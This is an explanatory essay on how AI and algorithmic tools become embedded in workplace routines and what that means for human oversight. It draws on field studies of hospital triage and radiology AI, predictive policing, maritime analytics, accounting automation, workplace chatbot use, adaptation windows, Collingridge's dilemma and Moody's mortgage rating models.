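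The staff had mostly welcomed the AI system. They understood what it was for, though some wished they had asked more questions at the start, and several had spent time helping the company improve it. But they saw using it as optional, so no group came to feel responsible for making it work. They glanced at the AI summary and relied mainly on what patients had written in their own words. Some copied the system's whole output into the medical record, others wrote their own summary, and sometimes they did both. When one patient answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts, a psychologist did not know the procedure and had to phone a manager. This gap in how the work was organised would have been just as dangerous if the system's urgency rating had been perfect.

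None of the interviewees knew of any formal evaluation of the system's usefulness or effectiveness. They appraised it informally, and the company acted on some of their feedback, such as by no longer making patients fill in the questionnaire again for a follow-up visit. Shortly before the interviews, however, senior managers had chosen to replace the system as part of a new contract for electronic health records, acting on a third party's advice rather than on this informal appraisal. One doctor complained that the system they had worked for years to get running would simply be traded in.

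In NPT's terms, this was a failure on almost every count. The implications for oversight are more mixed. Staff kept reading the patient's own words and forming their own view, so they would have had some chance of noticing if the system had rated an urgent case as trivial. But they may also have ignored ratings that were better than their own judgement. Interviews with 14 people, whom the researchers contacted through their managers, cannot show which happened more often.

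### Who does the new work, and who checks it

Two studies of radiology departments show that a tool can fit into the work more successfully and still leave doubts about who is checking it. In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust, which serves about 500,000 people, introduced BoneView, a commercial system that looks for fractures in x-rays. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) reports on the project from 2020 to 2024, based on 65 individual interviews and observations of meetings, workshops and radiographers at work.

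They organised their findings with the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 to help people understand why health technology projects run into trouble. It sorts possible complications into seven domains: the medical condition, the technology, its value, its adoption by staff and patients, the organisation, the wider context, and adaptation over time. NPT concentrates on the work people do, while NASSS covers matters such as law and finance that staff may have little power over. Severinsen and colleagues found NASSS useful for spotting problems during the project but weak at capturing how workflows and attitudes changed, even though it has a domain for adaptation over time.

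Clinicians doubted the supplier's evidence, so the trust tested BoneView on 1,600 of its own images at the first hospital and about 300 at the others. The results were close to the supplier's claims, which reassured staff. Between August and December 2023 the system went live at all five sites. The radiographers, who take the x-rays, now used its output to decide where patients should go next. They sent patients with a positive result to orthopaedics, sent most of those with a negative result home, and passed doubtful cases to a radiologist. In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home without waiting for a radiologist.

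The project involved radiologists from the start but did not consult the radiographers before introducing the system, although they were its main users. Many radiographers liked their larger role, but some were concerned that they had taken on more responsibility without extra training or pay. Under NPT, the failure to consult them was a serious lapse in cognitive participation, yet the system still went into use. Evidently, staff can make a tool work for at least the first year before anyone has properly asked for their commitment.

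The Norwegian workflow also included a check that did not depend on the radiographers' opinion of the tool. Radiologists still examined every image the next day, so the hospital could recall a patient whose fracture the system had missed. This limited how much time the radiologists saved, and saving their time had been the project's main purpose. The trust saw letting radiographers discharge patients with certain kinds of fracture without a radiologist's review as a possible later step. That would save far more time, but it would end the daily comparison that reveals missed fractures.

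A randomised trial in England tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest x-rays to the front of the queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports on 34 interviews conducted alongside the trial with staff at five hospital sites between September 2022 and January 2024. The researchers also interviewed staff from the company involved and held focus groups with 14 patients and carers. They grouped their findings under the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a list of factors that help or hinder a new practice.

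The tool's value depended heavily on the services around it. One department could already offer same-day scans, so its staff expected little benefit. At another site, a radiologist warned that doing these scans sooner would delay other patients' scans. Several patients pointed out that their own delays had come earlier, when a family doctor did not refer them for an x-ray.

Training taught staff that they remained responsible for the accuracy of every report, presumably to make them think for themselves. The most important finding for oversight is that radiographers still tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because dismissing a real cancer would be much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A manager who saw a high agreement rate might conclude that the radiographers trusted the tool, when many were only protecting themselves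 and their patients. The finding comes from interviews, not observation, so it does not show how often this happened. The researchers also could not interview staff at two sites that had pulled out of the trial, who may have been more critical.

All these systems predict or classify. Researchers have only begun to study over time how generative AI enters routine work. Irgang, Svedberg and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for an 18-month study, at 32 Swedish clinics, of a system that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. They intend to interview 40 doctors twice and examine whether and how the system becomes part of everyday routines. The study started after the clinics had begun using the system, so it may miss early decisions that shaped what followed.

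### Can a harmful tool become normal?

Reflexive monitoring resembles oversight because people gather information about a tool, judge it and change how they use it, but they judge it by whether they find it worthwhile. In the NoMAD survey, which researchers use to measure the four mechanisms, staff report whether they agree that a new practice is worthwhile and whether they value its effects on their own work. A nurse could truthfully answer yes because the risk score saves her ten minutes an hour, even if it is wrong about patients she never sees again. Staff also report whether they are aware of reports about the effects of the practice, but their answers could reveal harm only if somebody has investigated it and written a report.

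May and Finch describe a shift from explicit to tacit appraisal as an important signal that a practice is becoming embedded. In their research on remote dermatology, informal judgement based on clinical experience was associated with embedding, while formal evaluation, such as randomised trials, was associated with difficulties. This makes sense, since people do not keep evaluating what they take for granted. But it is worrying for oversight, because a hospital could lose its formal checks as a tool becomes normal, and experience is a poor way to detect errors that show up only across hundreds of cases.

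The MOVE trial, which May, Finch and Rapley use as an example, casts doubt on their argument that a practice is unlikely to become normal if nobody monitors it, because nobody corrects its errors. The trial's checklist became normal even though monitoring was the weakest of the four mechanisms. About 65 per cent of the nurses in the trial group received no useful feedback, and nobody audited their records. Fewer than 1 per cent of women were referred to specialist services, and the authors partly blame the lack of monitoring for the failure to notice this. The checklist appears to have helped women, but evidence of that benefit was not why it became normal.

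A harmful tool could become normal in the same way. Suppose the triage score is consistently too low for patients who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language. The nurses know what the score is for, support it, use it efficiently and find that it makes their shifts easier, so all four mechanisms are working even though the tool is doing harm. This differs from the normalisation of deviance, where people come to accept repeated departures from a rule, because nobody here has broken a rule.

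The theory is meant to explain how practices become normal, not whether they should, so a manager would be wrong to treat high scores on a survey like NoMAD as evidence that a system is safe.

### Who benefits and who carries the burden

May, Finch and Rapley partly address this objection in their 2026 account. They accept that NPT can be criticised for neglecting inequality, and they add questions about equity to each mechanism. For coherence, they ask whose understanding of the practice counts; for participation, who is recruited and on what terms; for collective action, who does the extra work, including patients and carers; and for reflexive monitoring, whose experience the evaluation records and whose feedback leads to changes. They also draw on critical race theory, which treats race as a basic organising principle of institutions, to ask whether apparently neutral procedures make racial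 inequality normal.

These questions would have drawn attention to the nurses' unrecognised work at Duke, and to the fact that in Norway the imaging department paid for BoneView while patients and the emergency department gained most of the benefit. The Swedish staff reported that patients who had language difficulties or were less used to digital services struggled with the long questionnaire and gave less information. Evaluators who asked only whether staff found the system worthwhile could have missed this, but they would probably have found it if they had also asked patients who had given up on the questionnaire.

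The reply works better for burdens that people can feel and describe than for errors that nobody can see from their own position. A patient with a misleadingly low triage score knows that she waited four hours, but not that the software put her behind people who were less ill. Asking for her feedback would not reveal the fault unless somebody also compared scores and outcomes for patients like her. May, Finch and Rapley want evaluations to track who benefits and who is burdened. That could include such a comparison, but they do not specify one. They also leave the equity questions out of their worked example, so it does not show whether those questions would have changed its conclusions.

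Asking these questions also doesn't determine who can act on the answers. In Sweden, staff had many criticisms, but a records contract determined when the system would be removed. Nurses at the triage desk could continue to view the score favourably, but the hospital would still have to record which patients needed an interpreter, check their scores against what happened to them, and give someone the authority to suspend the score if it was failing those patients.

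## How AI tools and routines change each other in daily use

When staff start using a new tool, they have to decide who operates it, who interprets its results and whose judgement counts when people disagree. Two organisations with the same tool may decide these questions differently. Staff may also change the tool, or persuade its provider to do so, and those changes can alter the work again. Official descriptions of the work can easily become outdated, so a manager may be overseeing a process that staff stopped following months ago.

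### The same scanner in two hospitals

Stephen Barley's 1986 study of computed tomography (CT) scanners, which use x-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body, is the best-known evidence that a technology does not determine how people divide the work. Barley observed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, before and for nearly nine months after they introduced CT scanning. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell and try to explain his findings in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*. The scanners were not AI, but as with many AI systems, people with formal authority came to depend on a machine that others might understand better.

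Suburban started with one radiologist (a doctor who interprets the images) and four technologists (who operate the machine). The radiologist and two of the technologists had worked with CT before. For three weeks the radiologist explained what he wanted, and he gave the technologists more discretion as they proved competent. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists ended up discreetly teaching the doctors, and some doctors asked them what a scan showed, which was the doctors' job to judge. The radiologists became anxious and hostile, and blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. They eventually retreated to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions about scanning.

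Urban relied on an experienced radiologist from outside, one of its own radiologists who had kept up with the literature, and eight technologists who had worked in other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next, which convinced the doctors that they were not trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors stayed away from the scanner to make the technologists more independent. The technologists followed them to their office with questions, which the doctors answered derisively, and two weeks later the doctors were back at the scanner.

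Urban later transferred the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent, and radiologists new to CT began taking turns there too. The arrival of inexperienced radiologists had distanced radiologists from technologists at Suburban, but Urban's new radiologists asked the technologists for help, and each group began to take directions from the other. Even so, Urban's doctors kept more of their traditional authority than Suburban's did.

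Black and colleagues explain the difference by relative expertise. People learn to operate the scanner by using it, and their expertise affects who operates it next time, so a small early lead can grow. In their computer model, the benefits of a new technology tend to arrive fastest when both occupations have similar expertise in operating it. But they built the model from Barley's own observations, so it shows only that expertise could have produced the two patterns. Barley studied only two hospitals, so the personalities of a few doctors may have mattered as much as expertise.

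Doctors formally outranked technologists in both places, so someone who knew only the hierarchy would have missed that technologists at Suburban were deciding how to scan patients. At the hypothetical triage desk, a policy that "the doctor decides" would be true of both a doctor who questions the risk score and one who asks the nurse what it means and does whatever she suggests.

### Changing the tool or changing the work

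Staff can sometimes change their software as well as the way they work. Paul Leonardi argued in 2011 that people tend to change the technology when they feel it stops them from reaching a goal, and to change their routine when they see that it would let them do something new. His example was simulation software for designing cars. He called the process imbrication, a word for the way roof tiles overlap, because each change rests on earlier ones and supports later ones.

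At the triage desk, for example, the software might calculate the risk score only after a nurse has filled in every field, which is too late for patients who arrive by ambulance. The nurses see this as a constraint and persuade the provider to show a provisional score after three entries. With an early score, they realise they could order a heart trace before the doctor arrives, so they change their routine. Doctors get used to finding the trace ready and complain that the screen has no space for the result. The provider adds one, and a high score now prompts the nurse to enter a heart trace.

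Nobody decided that a provisional score, calculated from three entries and possibly much less accurate than the full one, should determine who gets a heart trace. But a nurse who joins later would find that the screen and the work fit together neatly, and might assume that somebody had designed them that way.

Leonardi's account works best where users have some power over the technology, and radiologists in the United States often have very little. In 2019, when Sarah Lebovitz and her colleagues began observing how radiologists used AI, a clinical system could not keep learning after regulators approved it, and the vendor needed further approval to release an updated version. Radiologists who found a tool frustrating could therefore change only how they used it.

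At a large Finnish accounting firm, by contrast, accountants could control where an AI system operated. Ruissalo's *Transition to Human-AI Work* follows the introduction of the system, which predicts the account and tax value for each purchase invoice. Accountants could switch it on or off for each client, or turn it off for a single supplier. They had not chosen which of their tasks the firm would automate, but they could withdraw the system from invoices it handled badly. Users without such a switch can only put up with the output, work around it or ignore it.

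### Opening a result and acting on it

Usage records often cannot show which of these a user is doing. The clearest evidence comes from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a ten-month field study of three radiology departments in a large American teaching hospital. Radiologists there used AI tools to diagnose lung and breast cancer and to assess children's bone age. The study draws on more than 500 hours of observing 40 radiologists, over 1,000 documented diagnoses and 33 interviews.

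All three tools used neural networks, had high reported performance and did not explain their results. Radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion, then clicked to display the AI result, so all of them appeared to be using the tools. Only the lung specialists regularly took the results into account. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

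The lung specialists were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A single CT scan can contain hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone, and a real nodule may be hidden behind a rib. In most cases the researchers observed, the AI result differed from the radiologist's first opinion, usually because the tool had marked extra spots. The radiologists could not tell why it had marked one spot and not another, and at first this made them less certain.

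The radiologists investigated each of the AI tool's marks by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring images, changing the contrast and comparing the spot with older scans. A blood vessel continues from one image to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly, and a spot that has not grown for five years is probably harmless. One radiologist examined three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another quickly recognised that two marks were parts of bones protruding from the chest. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices".

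The departments differed in how far their radiologists investigated the AI results, and perhaps in how far they could. Attitudes to AI were broadly similar across departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. A CT scan has many layers to search, while a bone-age x-ray gives radiologists less to re-examine. The study cannot separate the effect of the type of image from other differences between the three departments, but it suggests that a hospital should ask what evidence people will have for checking an AI result, apart from the result itself.

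Investigating the marks made the lung specialists more confident in their diagnoses, but this does not prove that the diagnoses were more accurate. Several also felt reassured when neither they nor the tool had found a nodule. That is reasonable if the specialists and the tool make different mistakes, but if both tend to miss nodules behind ribs, their agreement would make the radiologist more confident that there is no cancer even when both have missed one.

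Sometimes people go further and use a system for show. Stella Pachidi and colleagues (2021) studied a telecommunications company where data scientists introduced a model to guide sales to business customers. The account managers relied on personal contact and long relationships with customers and did not want to change how they worked, so they only pretended to go along with the model. The data scientists also put on a show by presenting mainly the positive side of the technology.

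The account managers' strategy backfired because their apparent compliance and the data scientists' favourable presentations reinforced each other, and the company adopted the change in full. Predictions from large datasets replaced personal knowledge of customers as the accepted basis for sales decisions. Open refusal might at least have forced an argument about what the model could and could not do.

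This kind of symbolic use is a serious problem for oversight because it distorts the evidence managers use to make their next decision. Suppose account managers record that they followed the model's advice but keep choosing customers from experience. If sales stay steady, management will credit the model. Management may then cut the staff whose judgement produced the results, and find out how good the model is only when nobody is left to compensate for its weaknesses.

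To tell whether someone really uses an AI tool or only appears to, an overseer would need to know what the person thought before seeing the output and whether they changed their mind afterwards. The lung specialists already formed an opinion before seeing the output, so their hospital could have recorded their opinions before and after with little disruption. The account managers could have given false answers about their opinions too, so somebody would probably have had to watch them work.

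### How an interpreter becomes the decision-maker

When people do not understand an AI system's output, their organisation may ask somebody to explain it to them. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva (2022) observed such a role for 31 months in the Dutch police, which had introduced a machine-learning system to predict where and when crimes would occur. Intelligence officers had to translate its predictions for police managers.

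The officers began as messengers who passed the predictions on. Then they became interpreters, adding explanations that the system did not provide. Finally they acted as curators, choosing what managers saw and replacing the system's predictions with their own judgement. Neither the officers nor the managers could find out how the algorithm had reached a prediction, so the managers were in no position to contradict the officers. The researchers compare the officers to the one-eyed man who is king in the land of the blind.

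The intelligence officers' changes to the algorithm's predictions may have improved decisions. An officer might know that a series of burglaries ended with an arrest last week, while the algorithm still predicts more of them. But the changes also make the decisions hard to examine. Suppose patrols keep going to one poor neighbourhood and the police commission an audit of the algorithm for bias. The auditors could find that the predictions were fair, because the officers had chosen the neighbourhood themselves, or they could find a bias that the officers had been quietly correcting. Either way, the audit would test predictions that differ from the advice managers received.

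Intermediaries probably gain most power where the output is opaque and nobody else can check it against independent evidence. The nurses at Duke's hospital who took sepsis warnings to doctors were also intermediaries, but the doctors could examine the patients themselves. Similarly, a lung specialist can look at the scan. A police manager has no comparable way to check a predicted burglary, because it has not happened yet. If a patrol goes to the area and no burglary occurs, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the burglar.

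A hospital could create this kind of intermediary without meaning to. Suppose one triage nurse becomes known for understanding the risk score. Doctors start asking her whether a particular score is worth worrying about, and she tells them to ignore high scores in patients who have just climbed the stairs. Even if her advice is excellent, the doctors would be relying on a rule that the provider never tested and that isn't in any protocol, and they would lose access to it whenever she was away.

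### When checking becomes a job

Embedding an AI system in routines can also create a new role for people who check it. Tor Grønsund and Margunn Aanestad (2020) followed an organisation in international maritime trade for two years as it introduced an algorithm to automate analysis and prediction that had relied on its analysts' expertise. The organisation reorganised the work several times and created roles for improving the algorithm's accuracy, rather than simply replacing the analysts.

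The new work consisted of auditing and altering. In auditing, people established what had really happened (the "ground truth") and compared the algorithm's output with it. In altering, they used what they had learned to adjust the algorithm and the way the organisation collected its data. For example, an auditor might find that the algorithm had counted a ship's refuelling stop as a cargo delivery. Somebody could then correct the rule that identifies deliveries, and the next audit would show whether this worked.

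Here people changed the tool in response to what they found, as Leonardi's account predicts, and kept a record of the truth that did not depend on it. Correcting the algorithm is much stronger oversight than overriding it, because a correction can prevent the same error in later cases. It also requires people who know the subject well enough to establish the truth without the algorithm. If the organisation stops training such people, it may keep the role but have no one able to perform it.

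The Finnish accounting firm built checking into its software. Before the AI system arrived, accountants checked every posting. In the new design, the system lists predictions below a set confidence level, and an accountant validates or corrects them. Ruissalo conducted 66 interviews there between January 2020 and December 2021, as the system went from a pilot to about 100 client companies and then to full use. The accountants adapted and expanded their routines around the system, and their roles shifted gradually and subtly.

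Directing attention to doubtful cases is efficient, but it misses errors in the confident predictions. In an invented example, the system processes 1,000 invoices and is confident about 900 of them. If 30 of the 100 doubtful predictions are wrong, and 2 per cent of the confident ones, the accountants could catch every error on their list and still miss 18 of the 48. They would also get a distorted impression of the system, because they would see only its doubtful predictions. Someone would have to check a random sample of the confident predictions to estimate how many errors they contain.

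Staff can check a system usefully while still trusting it in some respects. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?*, a study of machine-learning systems in three operational areas of a European airline, treats trust and distrust as attitudes a person can hold at the same time. Someone might trust a system to process a large dataset but not to recognise unusual circumstances. The study found that the airline's choice between automating a decision and keeping people involved depended partly on how staff combined trust and distrust, and not only on how well the technology suited the task.

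It also identifies two practices that helped the airline's staff manage the conflict between efficiency and judgement. In "mindful evaluation", people critically assess when the AI system agrees with human expertise. In "proactive safeguarding", they set up arrangements to keep the system in line with actual operations. These practices roughly correspond to the maritime organisation's auditing and altering, though the airline study examines how people reconcile competing pressures and does not measure how many errors they catch.

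All this checking takes time. The lung specialists were already overworked, and each investigation made a diagnosis take longer. The maritime organisation had to staff new roles when it was supposed to be automating the work. Managers who bought a system to save labour will be tempted to cut this checking, especially if it isn't in any job description and they do not know that the system's results depend on it.

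### What the official process leaves out

In the four field studies that began with expert staff and a new algorithm, the official process did not fully show who was exercising judgement.

| Study | Who judged before | Who judged after | What the official process said | What an overseer who read only that would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebovitz and colleagues, radiology | Radiologists | Radiologists, though only the lung specialists regularly used the AI results to revise their opinions | Radiologists use the AI tool as an aid | Some radiologists investigated the results, while others ignored them or accepted them without much thought |
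| Pachidi and colleagues, telecom sales | Account managers, from personal contact with customers | Account managers at first, behind a show of compliance; later the model | Account managers use the model's predictions | Early compliance was no evidence that the model was guiding sales |
| Waardenburg and colleagues, policing | Police, from their own knowledge of crime | Increasingly the intelligence officers | Intelligence officers translate the algorithm's predictions for managers | The officers were substituting their own judgement |
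| Grønsund and Aanestad, maritime trade | Analysts | The algorithm, with people auditing and altering it | The algorithm automates the analysis | Its accuracy depended on continuing human work |

Some of the radiologists came close to following the AI system blindly, as people worry staff will. The police and the account managers had the opposite problem, because the official process overstated the algorithm's influence. An overseer who looked only for excessive reliance would have found little wrong with either group, even though managers in both places were mistaken about where their decisions came from.

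Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. People mostly follow conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that a group develops gradually and expects its members to keep to because they solve coordination problems. On this view, stricter instructions would not have made the Dutch officers pass on every prediction unchanged. The managers needed someone to make sense of the predictions, and the instructions did not tell the officers how.

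Herrmann describes ten ways of organising AI support for predictive maintenance, where a system estimates when a machine will need repair. In some, specialists from different departments interpret the output together and refine the rules. He does not conclude that organisations should eliminate informal practice. If the Dutch officers had discussed the predictions openly with managers and the algorithm's developers, their departures from it could have led to improvements. As it was, managers had no reliable way to learn from those departures.

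The four studies do not show how common these patterns are. Researchers chose the sites partly for access, and they would be less likely to study a site at length if its staff followed the manual exactly. The studies also examined predictive tools and appeared between 2020 and 2022, before organisations had much experience with generative AI.

### Generative AI and the private routine

A chatbot changes the problem because the same person can write the request, interpret the answer and decide what to do with it. In the master's thesis *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, Klenk (2026) observed this among seven employees in sales, financial control, marketing, engineering and management assistance at a small German electronics manufacturer. Between early June and mid-August 2025, Klenk shadowed them for a total of fourteen hours in two rounds and interviewed them for about four hours.

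The employees usually followed what Klenk calls the "Sandwich Model", in which a person frames the task, the AI system drafts something, and the person checks and refines the draft. It is reassuring in one sense that a human comes both first and last, but the division of labour was never fully settled. Employees took a task back whenever the system invented facts or got the formatting wrong, and handed over similar tasks again later.

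Over about ten weeks, users at the firm moved from trial and error to more stable habits, such as reusing prompts that had worked and breaking tasks into parts before giving them to the system. The tool and the routine therefore shaped each other, even though nobody needed to alter the underlying model. A template for how the system writes quotations is partly a setting of the tool and partly a rule about the work. If it leaves out a delivery condition, that condition could be missing from every quotation, including those of colleagues who copy the template.

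The Dutch police at least had an identifiable group of intermediaries. In the German firm, each employee interpreted the output alone and could now use the chatbot for tasks that might once have involved a colleague. Klenk warns that this may reduce mentoring and social learning. Working alone also removes an informal check, since a colleague who helps with a difficult calculation may notice that the whole approach is wrong. The chatbot's plausible text can also make an employee appear competent in a subject she does not understand well enough to check.

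Klenk recommends shared libraries of prompts, joint reviews of AI-supported work and checklists that make verification compulsory. A shared library would help oversight a good deal by giving managers templates to read in place of seven people's private habits, which they cannot see. The checklist is more doubtful, because an employee in a hurry can tick a box marked "verified" as easily as an account manager can pretend to follow a model. A checklist that asked her to name one thing she checked, and how, would be harder to fake, though completing it would take some of the time the chatbot saved.

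The study was small and short, and the firm had only recently started using generative AI, so the study cannot show whether employees kept checking carefully once the novelty wore off. But it suggests that generative AI can enter a routine through many small personal arrangements, long before there is an official process to compare them with.

Agents could make mutual adjustment even harder to follow. Herrmann points out that conventions emerge through negotiation and feedback, in which an AI agent might take part. Suppose nurses learn that the triage agent orders a blood test at once if the notes mention chest pain, but waits for a doctor if they mention only breathlessness. They start writing "chest discomfort" for breathless patients who worry them. The provider later uses the notes to update the agent. Because so few of those patients had heart trouble, the agent begins to treat mild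 chest discomfort as less urgent. A manager who investigated why patients with heart attacks were now waiting longer would find nothing wrong in the triage protocol, and the agent's log would show only that it had acted on what the nurses wrote.

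## When an AI system can still be changed, and why change stops

Users and managers tend to make most of their changes to a technology, or to how they use it, soon after it arrives. This period is called the adaptation window. After it closes, changes largely stop, often while known problems remain unsolved. People may still have every formal power to correct the system, but they seldom think of doing so.

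### The first few months

In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski studied process technologies, the equipment and software an organisation uses to make products or deliver services, in three manufacturing and service organisations. They found a short burst of changes after a technology was introduced, followed by long stretches of routine use, whereas most earlier writers had assumed that users improve such technologies gradually as they gain experience. Later changes came in episodes, when something happened that users had not expected or when they discovered something new.

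*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (1993), a companion article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that effort and attention fall dramatically after the first few months of use. It suggests that people had missed this pattern because most research had looked at whole firms or factories. A factory that installs a new machine every three months can show steady improvement even if nobody modifies any machine after its first three months. Similarly, a hospital with 40 AI systems could truthfully report continuous improvement even if nobody had changed the triage score for two years.

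Change stops for several reasons. One is production pressure. A triage nurse with a full waiting room will deal with the next patient before she writes to the software company. Another is habit. Once people take a way of working for granted and build it into standard procedures, they no longer see it as a choice somebody made. The project team also disperses, as the provider's engineers move on to the next customer and the hospital's project manager gets another project. A nurse who notices a fault may then not know whom to tell.

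The last reason is that people learn to live with problems. Suppose the risk score is too low for patients who arrive by ambulance, because their blood pressure is missing for the first ten minutes. In the first month, nurses complain. By the sixth, they add 20 points in their heads and teach new colleagues to do the same. If the provider then fixes the fault without telling them, they will keep adding 20 points to a score that is now correct. Tyre and Orlikowski write more generally that a technology and its setting "congeal" with unresolved problems inside them.

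A manager can relieve production pressure by giving staff time, and can keep part of the project team together. Habits and tolerated problems are harder to deal with, because the people who would have to report them no longer see them as worth reporting.

The evidence comes from three organisations and is more than thirty years old, so it can't show how long the window for changing an AI system stays open. The window might be longer for a chatbot that staff can reconfigure in an afternoon than for factory equipment, but it might be much shorter if the chatbot works well enough on the first day that nobody feels a need to adapt it.

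### Adaptation that never stops

Some research describes adaptation as continuous. Orlikowski herself took this view two years later, in her study of the customer service department where specialists began helping on each other's calls. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, nobody had anticipated much of what was new in the department's work from one period to the next. She thought the details were specific to that firm, but that continuing, unplanned adaptation was probably general.

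Similar evidence exists for recent AI systems. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in established firms, cites recent research in which organisations kept finding applications for digital technology and improving their use of it after they gained access. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of one organisation, argues that general-purpose AI models arrive unfinished, so users have to complete them. For example, users may have to convert a table into plain text before a language model can handle it properly. On this account, a workaround is part of putting the system into use rather than a deviation, so adoption is continuous.

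These findings are compatible with adaptation windows if people keep changing their own work after they stop changing the technology. The nurses who add 20 points are still adapting, quite skilfully, but their adaptation makes the fault easier to tolerate, so people who could repair it are less likely to hear about it. A manager who wants to know whether a system can still be corrected should therefore look at changes to the work separately from changes to the system.

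### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem for whole societies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital could easily have rejected the triage risk score in the first week, but it had no evidence of harm. Two years later it may have that evidence, but it has also redesigned the form, cut a post and planned its beds around the score. Collingridge favoured decisions whose mistakes people can recognise and reverse cheaply.

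However, the dilemma is easiest to defend as a tendency with many exceptions, because control need not decline steadily. A scandal, a new law or a cheaper alternative can make an old technology easy to change again, and an early design may already be hard to change if one powerful company controls it.

Adaptation windows partly support this objection, because the later bursts of change that Tyre and Orlikowski found would be hard to explain if control only declined. But the initial decline is a bigger problem than the dilemma suggests, because attention inside an organisation can fade within months, whereas Collingridge was thinking of technologies that spread through a society over decades. A hospital may stop adapting its triage score before it has treated enough patients to find a fault that affects one in 200.

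The test has a limit, though, because Tyre and Orlikowski studied how much people changed their technologies, while Collingridge was concerned with how much they could have changed them. In the twentieth month, for example, the hospital might still be able to correct the score with one telephone call, and fail to do so only because nobody is looking. Or the staff might know about a fault but find that removing the score has become too expensive. A scheduled review would help in the first case, but in the second the hospital would also need money, staff and a working alternative.

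### How Moody's kept changing its model

Starting to change a system again does not guarantee that its faults will be corrected either. In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser examine Moody's, a credit rating agency that changed its software repeatedly for years and still failed disastrously. Moody's rated residential mortgage-backed securities, which issuers create by pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors claims on the repayments. Issuers divide each security into slices called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first, while those in the riskiest take the first losses. Moody's gave each tranche a grade, the highest being AAA.

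The study relies heavily on official investigations of the 2008 financial crisis, including a 662-page report that drew on more than 700 witnesses. Investigators interviewed 19 current or former Moody's employees, and the researchers also had over 600 pages of the firm's memos, emails and other documents. Most witnesses testified under oath, but people explaining a disaster afterwards may remember their doubts selectively. The emails are particularly valuable because employees wrote them before they knew how large the losses would be.

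To rate a security, a Moody's analyst ran the issuer's spreadsheet of loans through a model that estimated the expected loss and how large a cushion against losses the AAA tranche would need. The analyst recommended a rating, and a committee discussed it and voted. Moody's ran an updated spreadsheet through the model before publishing the rating, and monitored the security afterwards. The firm replaced or extended the model twice.

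| Introduced | Model | Data on loans | Main innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Factor-based model | Loan histories from 1987 to 1992, with supplementary sources | Estimated losses systematically from the features of loans |
| 2003 | M3 | Over 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit | Simulated how loans would perform in 1,250 economic scenarios |
| 2006 | M3 Subprime | About 2 million subprime loans over ten years | Examined how several risks combine in one pool |

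The market was changing much faster. Subprime lending (loans to people with poor credit) grew from $160 billion in 2000 to $520 billion in 2004. The share of mortgages that required little or no documentation rose from around 2 per cent to more than 27 per cent. In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities that were at most about eighteen months old. By mid-2008, according to Omidvar and colleagues, it had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage tranches it had rated AAA.

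Omidvar and colleagues use the term "dynamic inertia" for this failure to adapt, which is caused by the changes an organisation itself makes. They compare the rating routine to a spring that absorbs each stretch until it snaps. They identify four mechanisms behind this inertia.

The first is bounded retheorisation, which means making small amendments to a model's theory when the world has changed substantially. In the record Moody's used, house prices had fallen in individual states but never across the whole country. The firm therefore kept its link between state prices and defaults and gave almost no weight to a national fall. It derived loss curves for subprime loans from the history of safer loans. One manager compared using historical relationships to following legal precedent.

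The sedimentation of assumptions also meant that Moody's kept trusting the same inputs after their meaning had changed. It used FICO scores, a standard American measure of creditworthiness, to predict who would default. But borrowers had learned how to improve their scores artificially, and lenders were checking less of what borrowers told them. A score of 700 was now weaker evidence that the borrower would repay than it had been in 1996, although it looked the same in the spreadsheet. Moody's also assumed that better technology had made lenders' data more reliable, and before 2007 it did not think it needed the results of checks on those data.

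The simulation of the unknown future gave the firm confidence that it had considered the worst. Moody's loaded new economic data every quarter, and the model projected them forward, with each simulated period depending on the one before. A simplified, invented version shows why 1,250 scenarios can miss a crash:

next quarter's house-price growth = ½ × this quarter's growth + a random shock

Suppose prices are rising at 2 per cent a quarter, and the worst shock in the historical data is −1 percentage point. Then simulated prices can never fall by more than 2 per cent in a quarter, however many scenarios the firm runs, because extra scenarios only fill in the range of futures the model already allows. A national fall of 38 per cent, the figure a Moody's manager later gave for the crisis, would take about six years of the worst shock every quarter.

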